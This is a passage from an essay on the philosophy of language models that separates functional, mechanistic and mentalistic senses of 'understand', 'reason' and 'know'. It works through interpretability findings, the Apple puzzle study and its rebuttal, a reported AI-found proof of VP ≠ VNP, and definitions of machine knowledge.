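The argument keeps to one meaning, and its conclusion is modest. Grzankowski and colleagues accept it in principle but think critics often apply it too quickly, because a system can have a *competence* (the internal knowledge or skill) that its *performance* on a particular occasion does not show. For example, tired people make grammatical mistakes in languages they know well. Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but they receive the word as chunks called tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", not as individual letters. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore compare the failure to a problem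 of perception.

People have predictable lapses too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's, and few would conclude from this that people can't reason. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died instead of the father.

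These objections work only against claims about mechanism or about minds. In the functional sense, a model that miscounts the r's cannot count letters in ordinary text, whatever the reason. In the mechanism sense, explaining the error by tokens requires evidence, just as claiming that the model doesn't understand does. If tokens cause the error, the model should do better when someone types the word with spaces between its letters. A similar explanation is hard to find for BERT, since the altered items were about as long and as easy to read as the originals, and BERT's accuracy fell to chance on the whole set, not on one odd question.

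Grzankowski and colleagues also raise a "specificity problem" about how much like a person a system has to be. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. A theorist who includes this discomfort in the definition of belief may deny that a language model believes anything, while one who requires only simple assertions or sensible choices may have to accept that a chess computer has beliefs. An argument can equivocate between strict and loose definitions of this kind. Suppose a critic shows that a model's mistakes about stories differ from a child's, and concludes that it does not understand stories. The evidence concerns humanlike understanding, but readers will probably take the conclusion to mean that the model cannot follow a plot.

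Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go further than Grzankowski and colleagues. They call it the *Performance–Existence Fallacy* to treat poor performance as evidence of a lack of linguistic or cognitive capacities. Children make things up and burst into tears because an imaginary friend told them to, and adults remember events that never happened, yet nobody doubts that they have thoughts and feelings. It would be unfair for aliens with perfect recall to conclude that humans have no minds because we can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

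The examples show only that poor performance is weak evidence against having a *mind*, so they do not support so broad a principle. Poor performance can still be good evidence against having a particular *capacity*. A child who answers long-division questions at random has a mind but does not understand long division. Cappelen and Dever introduce the label "loosely", and they discuss harder cases later in their book. But anyone who used these examples to dismiss Niven and Kao's result would be equivocating, because the examples concern the mentalistic sense of "understanding" and the result concerns the other two.

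### Looking inside

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, agree that neither success nor failure on a test is conclusive. They recommend better-controlled tests, along with experiments on the model's internal workings. These experiments need to test whether the model uses the information found inside it, because it may not. For example, when researchers erased a model's internal information about whether nouns were singular or plural, the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which is strong evidence that it had relied on that information.

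Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, sort findings about models' internal workings into three tiers of understanding, all in the mechanism sense. A model has *conceptual understanding* when it represents the many appearances of a thing in a single way. Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to pictures and to descriptions in different languages. A model with *state-of-the-world understanding* connects such features into facts and can also track changes. A model with *principled understanding* uses a rule to generate facts instead of storing them separately.

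The best-known evidence that a model can track a changing situation comes from Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", without showing it a board or the rules. Kenneth Li, one of the researchers, compares the model to a crow that has listened to many games through a window and begins to call out legal moves. The players find seeds by its perch, arranged as a copy of the board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new position.

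Neel Nanda and colleagues did something similar with Othello-GPT, training 64 simple detectors, one for each square, to read the square's state from the model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had looked for "black" and "white" with such detectors and failed. Nanda and colleagues looked for "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, and could read the whole board almost perfectly. When they edited the model's internal activity, for example to change a square from "mine" to "empty", its moves fitted the edited board.

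The edits show that Othello-GPT relies on a representation of the board. A score alone could not have shown this, because a model might also predict legal moves from learned patterns in which moves tend to follow which. The finding also bears on Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment, since the model recovered a hidden state of affairs from form alone. However, a board with 64 squares and strict rules is a very simple world, and the finding does not show that the model retrieves anyone's communicative intent or that a chatbot keeps an equally good record of the characters in a novel.

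These models can work in untidy ways. Preliminary analysis suggests that Othello-GPT relies on many narrow rules, such as one that applies only after a move on square A4 when the neighbouring squares are in a particular state. Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the sum's last digit to get 95. Melanie Mitchell has suggested that such untidiness counts against understanding. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need compact rules because they cannot keep a thousand separate ones in mind, while a model can.

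Mitchell could accept all of these findings and still decline to say that the models understand. If she also expects the same successes and mistakes on new problems as Beckmann and Queloz do, their remaining disagreement is verbal by Chalmers's test. If she expects the patchwork to fail where a compact rule would succeed, the disagreement is real, and further tests could help settle it.

### Bender against Bubeck

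On 25 March 2025, the Computer History Museum in California held a public debate on whether language models really understand or just mimic their training data. Emily Bender argued that they do not understand, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author of the 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", argued that they do.

According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender said that human understanding draws on context and cues from the speaker, while language models learn only from the form of words. This is close to the definition she and Koller had used, in which understanding means getting from words to what the speaker wants. She said a chatbot's output makes sense only because readers make sense of it. She added that plausible answers only test how closely a system models its training data, and that anyone who claims more must not hide the data.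 This is reasonable, because outsiders who can't see the data can't easily rule out that a model was trained on the test questions.

Bubeck said that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder". He described models' progress from high-school mathematics to problems that no human can solve alone, but he did not think benchmarks could show understanding. In his view, people had to judge it by talking to a system and probing how deep it could go. This uses "understanding" in the functional sense, but replaces a fixed test with conversation. He then suggested a different question, whether the chatbot had helped its user understand more.

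That question is about the user. A good textbook can help people understand a subject without understanding anything itself. The museum's account does not report Bubeck inferring that a chatbot understands because it helps people, so he was changing the subject, not equivocating. But his suggestion does not answer Bender. Her argument does not show that he is wrong about the benefits either, unless she adds the octopus argument's prediction that a system that never works out what anyone means will eventually fail. Without that prediction, such a system might still help a mathematician with a proof.

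Both also doubted that benchmarks show understanding and disliked talk of chatbots as if they were people. Bender pointed out that exams for humans are meant to measure understanding, not how well somebody has developed a person to perform a task. It is fair to trust an exam when a person passes it and not when a model does, because long experience supports the bridging claim that people who pass a good exam usually understand the subject. BERT's 77% shows why the same claim needs separate evidence for machines.

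Bender and Bubeck disagreed most clearly about what people should do. Bender urged schools, hospitals and courts not to accept synthetic text as a quick solution, because she thinks it is worse than nothing. Bubeck advised people to try the tools and see whether they are useful. A hospital could test these views without defining "understand" by comparing how patients fare with and without a chatbot.

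## The same shift with "reason" and "know"

"Reason" has three senses that match those of "understand". In the functional sense, people reason well if they reach correct conclusions on problems that take several steps. In the mechanism sense, reasoning is a process in which the conclusion depends on valid steps. In the mentalistic sense, it is something an agent does with its beliefs, such as weighing whether to take a job. If a pupil copies answers from the back of a textbook and then fills in plausible working, he reasons about those problems only in the functional sense, and copying won't help him when the teacher sets a problem that isn't in the book.

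Many researchers say explicitly that they use the functional sense. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, judge reasoning by models' outputs and leave open whether models follow a humanlike procedure. They count a response as a reasoning failure if it departs from the expected logic, relevance or factual correctness. Factual correctness is an odd criterion to include. A model that produced "All fish have gills; whales are fish; so whales have gills" would be mistaken about biology, but it would have reasoned faultlessly from its premises.

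### What the label "reasoning model" settles

Companies market many of their models as "reasoning models". The label means that developers have trained the model to write out intermediate steps, often at great length, before it answers. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) describes how developers first train the model on many worked examples and then use reinforcement learning, which trains by reward, to encourage long chains of steps. The label therefore describes how developers trained the model and how it produces an answer, but it doesn't settle whether the model reasons.

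Writing out steps tends to raise a model's scores. Each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so it can use the steps as scratch paper, and Højer cites a mathematical result that this extends what a model can compute. But the steps need not be the process that produced the answer. Højer also cites experiments by Stechly and colleagues in which invalid steps still improved performance on some tasks, so the improvement on those tasks cannot have come from the steps being valid. To find out whether an answer depends on a particular step, a researcher can change the step and see whether the answer changes. Without such a test, anyone who argues "this is a reasoning model, so its answer rests on the reasons it gives" has moved from the label sense of "reasoning" to the mechanism sense.

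### Højer on logic, Floridi on wet lawns

Højer denies that language models reason, mainly in the mechanism sense. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasoning is thinking about something logically and systematically.
2. A language model is a *Markov kernel*, a function κ that takes a text *x* and gives each possible next word *y* a probability, κ(*y* | *x*).
3. Training fits these probabilities to the training text. It does not force them to obey logic.
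4. So any logic in the output reflects regularities in the text, and the model does not reason.

The second line is true but gives the argument little support, since a program that derived each conclusion by strict logical rules and gave it a probability of 1 would also be a Markov kernel. The argument depends mainly on the third line, which needs a further premise, that a model cannot learn logical rules as a by-product of fitting text. This premise is far from obvious, since Othello-GPT learned a representation of the board as a by-product of predicting moves. Højer says nobody knows whether language models can in principle enforce logical structure, though he cites evidence that they cannot. His conclusion is therefore stronger than his premises support, but he states his definition and uses it consistently.

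Højer also proposes two measures of how closely a model's output follows logic. The first uses changes that don't affect a text's logic, such as replacing "football" with "cricket" throughout. The model's predictions before and after should differ by no more than a small amount, ε. He measures the difference by *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two predictions give to any set of next words. For the second measure, when *y* follows from *x* by a rule of inference, the model should give *y* a probability of at least 1 − δ. Suppose a model reads "If it rains, the football is off. It is raining. So the football is" and gives "off" a probability of 0.97. Then δ is at least 0.03. If the probability falls to 0.90 when the sport is cricket, ε is at least 0.07.

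These measures need some refinement, since a flawless reasoner who divided the probability between "off" and "cancelled" would score badly on δ. They also test only behaviour. Højer says that they would show only how stable the kernel is, so no result on them, even a perfect one, could persuade him that a model reasons. He can still cite models' logical inconsistencies in support of his view, as he does, because one lapse can show that a system does not strictly follow a rule, while no number of successes can prove that it does.

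Højer would like researchers to replace "reasoning" with "inference", which in machine learning usually means prediction. But "inference" is ambiguous too. In logic, it means a step from premises to a conclusion, and Højer uses it this way himself when he contrasts regularities in data with "logical inference".

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) discusses *abduction*, reasoning from an effect to a likely cause. For example, someone comes home to a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. A more careful reasoner compares several explanations. If a laptop is missing and there are footprints by the window, a burglar may have taken it, or a friend may have borrowed it and left by the window, but a broken lock makes the burglar more likely.

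Floridi and colleagues deny that language models perform abduction, though they accept that the models often appear to. The models offer plausible explanations, and on some tests they choose between explanations nearly as well as people do. Floridi and colleagues say the models have "a stochastic core and an abductive appearance", because they choose words by learned probabilities, without explicit logical rules or deliberate testing of hypotheses. On this account, a model names Neil Armstrong as the first person on the Moon because his name is the most likely continuation of the sentence.

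Floridi and colleagues agree that a Bayesian network, a program that can calculate the most probable illness from a patient's symptoms, is effectively inferring the best explanation, so probability alone cannot be the obstacle. The difference must be that the network assigns probabilities to illnesses while a language model assigns them to words. But a model might calculate its word probabilities using internal representations of illnesses. Lacking *explicit* rules does not rule this out, since few people could state the rule they follow when they infer why a lawn is wet. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether models contain such representations. Until researchers settle that question, the denial by Floridi and colleagues is an open claim about mechanism, with a trace of the mentalistic sense in the word "deliberate".

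### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Højer also cites *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple that became the best-known evidence against reasoning models. It used four puzzles that could be lengthened without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping red and blue checkers along a line and restacking blocks.

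Each model tried each puzzle 25 times at every size, and a program checked its moves. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored close to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight. Claude failed River Crossing with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. As the models neared collapse, they wrote fewer intermediate steps, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method did not help.

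Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Listing the moves for 15 disks would take more than 300,000 tokens, while Lawsen put the output limits at 64,000 or 100,000, depending on the model. In River Crossing, the models scored zero on puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution if the boat holds only three people. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

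Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and those with six or more pairs. Most of their finding still holds, because the collapse starts well below both limits. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models stopped early to save space. But with eight disks, the models typically made a wrong move at around move 40 of 255, which stopping early doesn't explain.

Occasional slips might explain part of the collapse. A player who gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake will finish a 31-move puzzle 73% of the time and a 255-move puzzle only 8% of the time, with no loss of skill. The same player would finish an 11-move River Crossing puzzle 90% of the time, so slips at this rate do not explain why Claude failed there. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few worked examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, the models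 relied partly on familiarity.

These results support the functional claim that the models of early 2025 could not reliably write out solutions to long or unfamiliar puzzles of this sort. The title's phrase "illusion of thinking" suggests that the models only appeared to think, but the experiment found a limit to what they could do. Someone who can multiply two-digit numbers in their head, but not six-digit ones, is really multiplying the two-digit ones. Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025) asked whether reasoning models can reason through problems and answered, "Sure, up to a point", which is closer to the results than the study's title.

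The sense shifts more clearly when Shojaee and colleagues explain that they did not let the models write and run programs because they want to separate the use of tools from "genuine understanding". They cite Searle's Chinese room, but the man in the room gives perfect answers. If Searle is right, a model that solved every puzzle would still understand nothing, which makes puzzle scores irrelevant. Shojaee and colleagues cannot rely on his argument and also use low scores as evidence against understanding. Their other example, a mathematics teacher who makes students integrate by hand, works better. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the students grasp the method. This is the mechanism sense of "understanding", in which a low score can be evidence.

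Lawsen makes a similar move in the other direction, concluding from the short programs that the models "understand the algorithmic solution". But the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard exercise, so a model could have memorised it.

### A proof that nobody had written

Memorisation cannot explain the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, that first Anthropic and then OpenAI released on 23 November 2026. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the rows are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. In larger tables, both are sums of an enormous number of products. The determinant can be calculated quickly using only additions and multiplications, and the conjecture implies that the permanent cannot. Anthropic's proof shows that for a table with *n* rows, the number of these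 operations needed to calculate the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of *n*.

An internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, wrote the paper and translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to 张 (2026) in *Science and Technology Daily* (*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), explains that the proof divides the problem into two cases and uses almost no algebraic geometry, although researchers in a well-known programme had hoped to solve the problem with algebraic geometry. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that checking such proofs in Lean meets a much higher standard than journals normally require.

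The proof refutes the claim that language models could not reach correct conclusions on long, unfamiliar problems. It also refutes the claim that their apparent reasoning must be copied from someone else, since there was nothing to copy. Fortnow held a milder version of the first view. In 2022 he wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his own informal proofs, and in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) he admits he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs themselves. His view was a forecast about ability, so events could show it was wrong.

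Denials in the mechanism sense fare better, though not all equally well. Lean checks the finished proof, which shows that each step follows but not that the model found the proof by taking those steps. Mathematicians often guess a result first and fill in the steps afterwards. Still, BERT could score well by looking for the word "not", and a comparable trick is hard to imagine for a long argument in which every step has to hold. Critics can still say that the model merely matches patterns, but they should now explain how pattern matching produces valid new proofs and how it differs from reasoning. Supporters have no full explanation either. Ten days after the proofs appeared, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), "We have no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do."

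Højer's complaint that language models offer no guarantee of logical consistency also still holds, because Lean, not the model, provides the guarantee. Floridi and colleagues similarly say that models produce explanations without checking them, but they exempt models that work with other systems. People who repeat this claim should include the exemption, or listeners will think the claim covers a model that has a proof checker.

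The proof has no bearing on whether a model deliberates or believes anything. A few days earlier, after Anthropic's models had produced another celebrated proof, Aaronson mocked the doubters in a post titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). He had to add a note that he was being ironic, because some readers thought he was insulting the models. The joke works against people who called models parrots and meant that they could not do mathematics, but not against those who meant that models have no communicative intent, because a proof is valid whether or not anyone meant it.

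Melanie Mitchell appeared on the *Quanta Magazine* podcast episode *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* in August 2026. According to its introduction, she regards AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human cognitive mechanisms, and thinks researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. She recommends adapting the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals. One of her cautionary tales is about Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements his questioners made without noticing.

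The magazine sums up Mitchell's view as the claim that AI does not "think" or "reason" like humans. This denies reasoning in the mechanism sense, and the words "like humans" are essential. Her claim would still be true if a model proved a theorem by a method unlike any human's. Without "like humans", it becomes the claim that AI does not reason, which the proof of VP ≠ VNP may well refute.

### Three ways to know

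"Know" is ambiguous in a similar way. A quiz contestant who says "Canberra" knows the capital of Australia, at least in the sense that she answers correctly. If she passes on the capital of Kiribati instead of guessing, she also knows what she doesn't know. Many philosophers have required more than a correct answer. The traditional definition of knowledge is *justified true belief*, which means she must believe that the capital is Canberra and have a good reason to believe it.

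Researchers have often credited a language model with knowing a fact if it answers correctly, for example by completing "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". But the same model may answer "Hamburg" when the question is worded differently. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) therefore took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a model.

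| Knowledge as | What the model needs |
|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | Confidence in the fact and in everything that follows from it, and in nothing that contradicts it |
| Justified true belief | Confidence in the fact, and a rationale for it |
| Something basic, with no further analysis | The fact stored in a "knowledge bank" |
| A product of intellectual virtue | Confidence in the fact that comes only from aiming at the truth |
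| Belief that predicts well | Being probably right about the fact and about relevant facts that follow from it |

The first definition is too strict even for people. To know the basic rules of arithmetic, a person would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has thought of. The second may be too lenient, at least as Fierro and colleagues apply it, because they allow rationales produced by ad hoc methods. A reason someone gives afterwards may not be why they hold the belief, just as a model's written steps may not be what produced its answer.

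Fierro and colleagues also found a shift in meaning in research on "knowledge editing", which tries to change a single fact inside a model. Researchers typically accept one correct answer as evidence that a model knows a fact before the edit, but to conclude that the edit has worked, they also require correct answers to paraphrases of the question. A model could therefore be said to "know" the old fact on evidence that would not be enough to show it knows the new one.

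Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists. The two groups preferred different definitions of knowledge, and respondents disagreed about when a language model can be said to know something. Fierro and colleagues think this disagreement comes largely from the definitions. To the extent that it does, it is verbal by Chalmers's test.

Even with the VP ≠ VNP proof, people might disagree about whether Claude knows that the conjecture is true. Its truth is not in doubt, and a computer-checked proof is ample justification, so the remaining question is whether Claude believes it. Fierro and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it is much more confident of that claim than of the alternatives, which experiments can test. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings can have beliefs will still say that Claude does not know that the conjecture is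 true.

None of this measures how well a model recognises the limits of what it can answer. One way to measure that is to take the questions it fails to answer correctly and calculate the share on which it guessed instead of declining to answer.

A low rate does not mean that a model can answer more questions. Suppose that one model answers 70 questions out of 100 correctly, guesses wrongly on 18 and declines the other 12. Its rate is 18 out of 30, or 60%. A second model answers 50 correctly, guesses wrongly on 2 and declines 48, so its rate is 2 out of 50, or 4%. The second model answers fewer questions correctly but is much better at declining those it can't answer. The answers it gives are right 96% of the time, compared with 80% for the first. The second model is better for someone who can't easily check the answers, but the first is probably better for someone who can.
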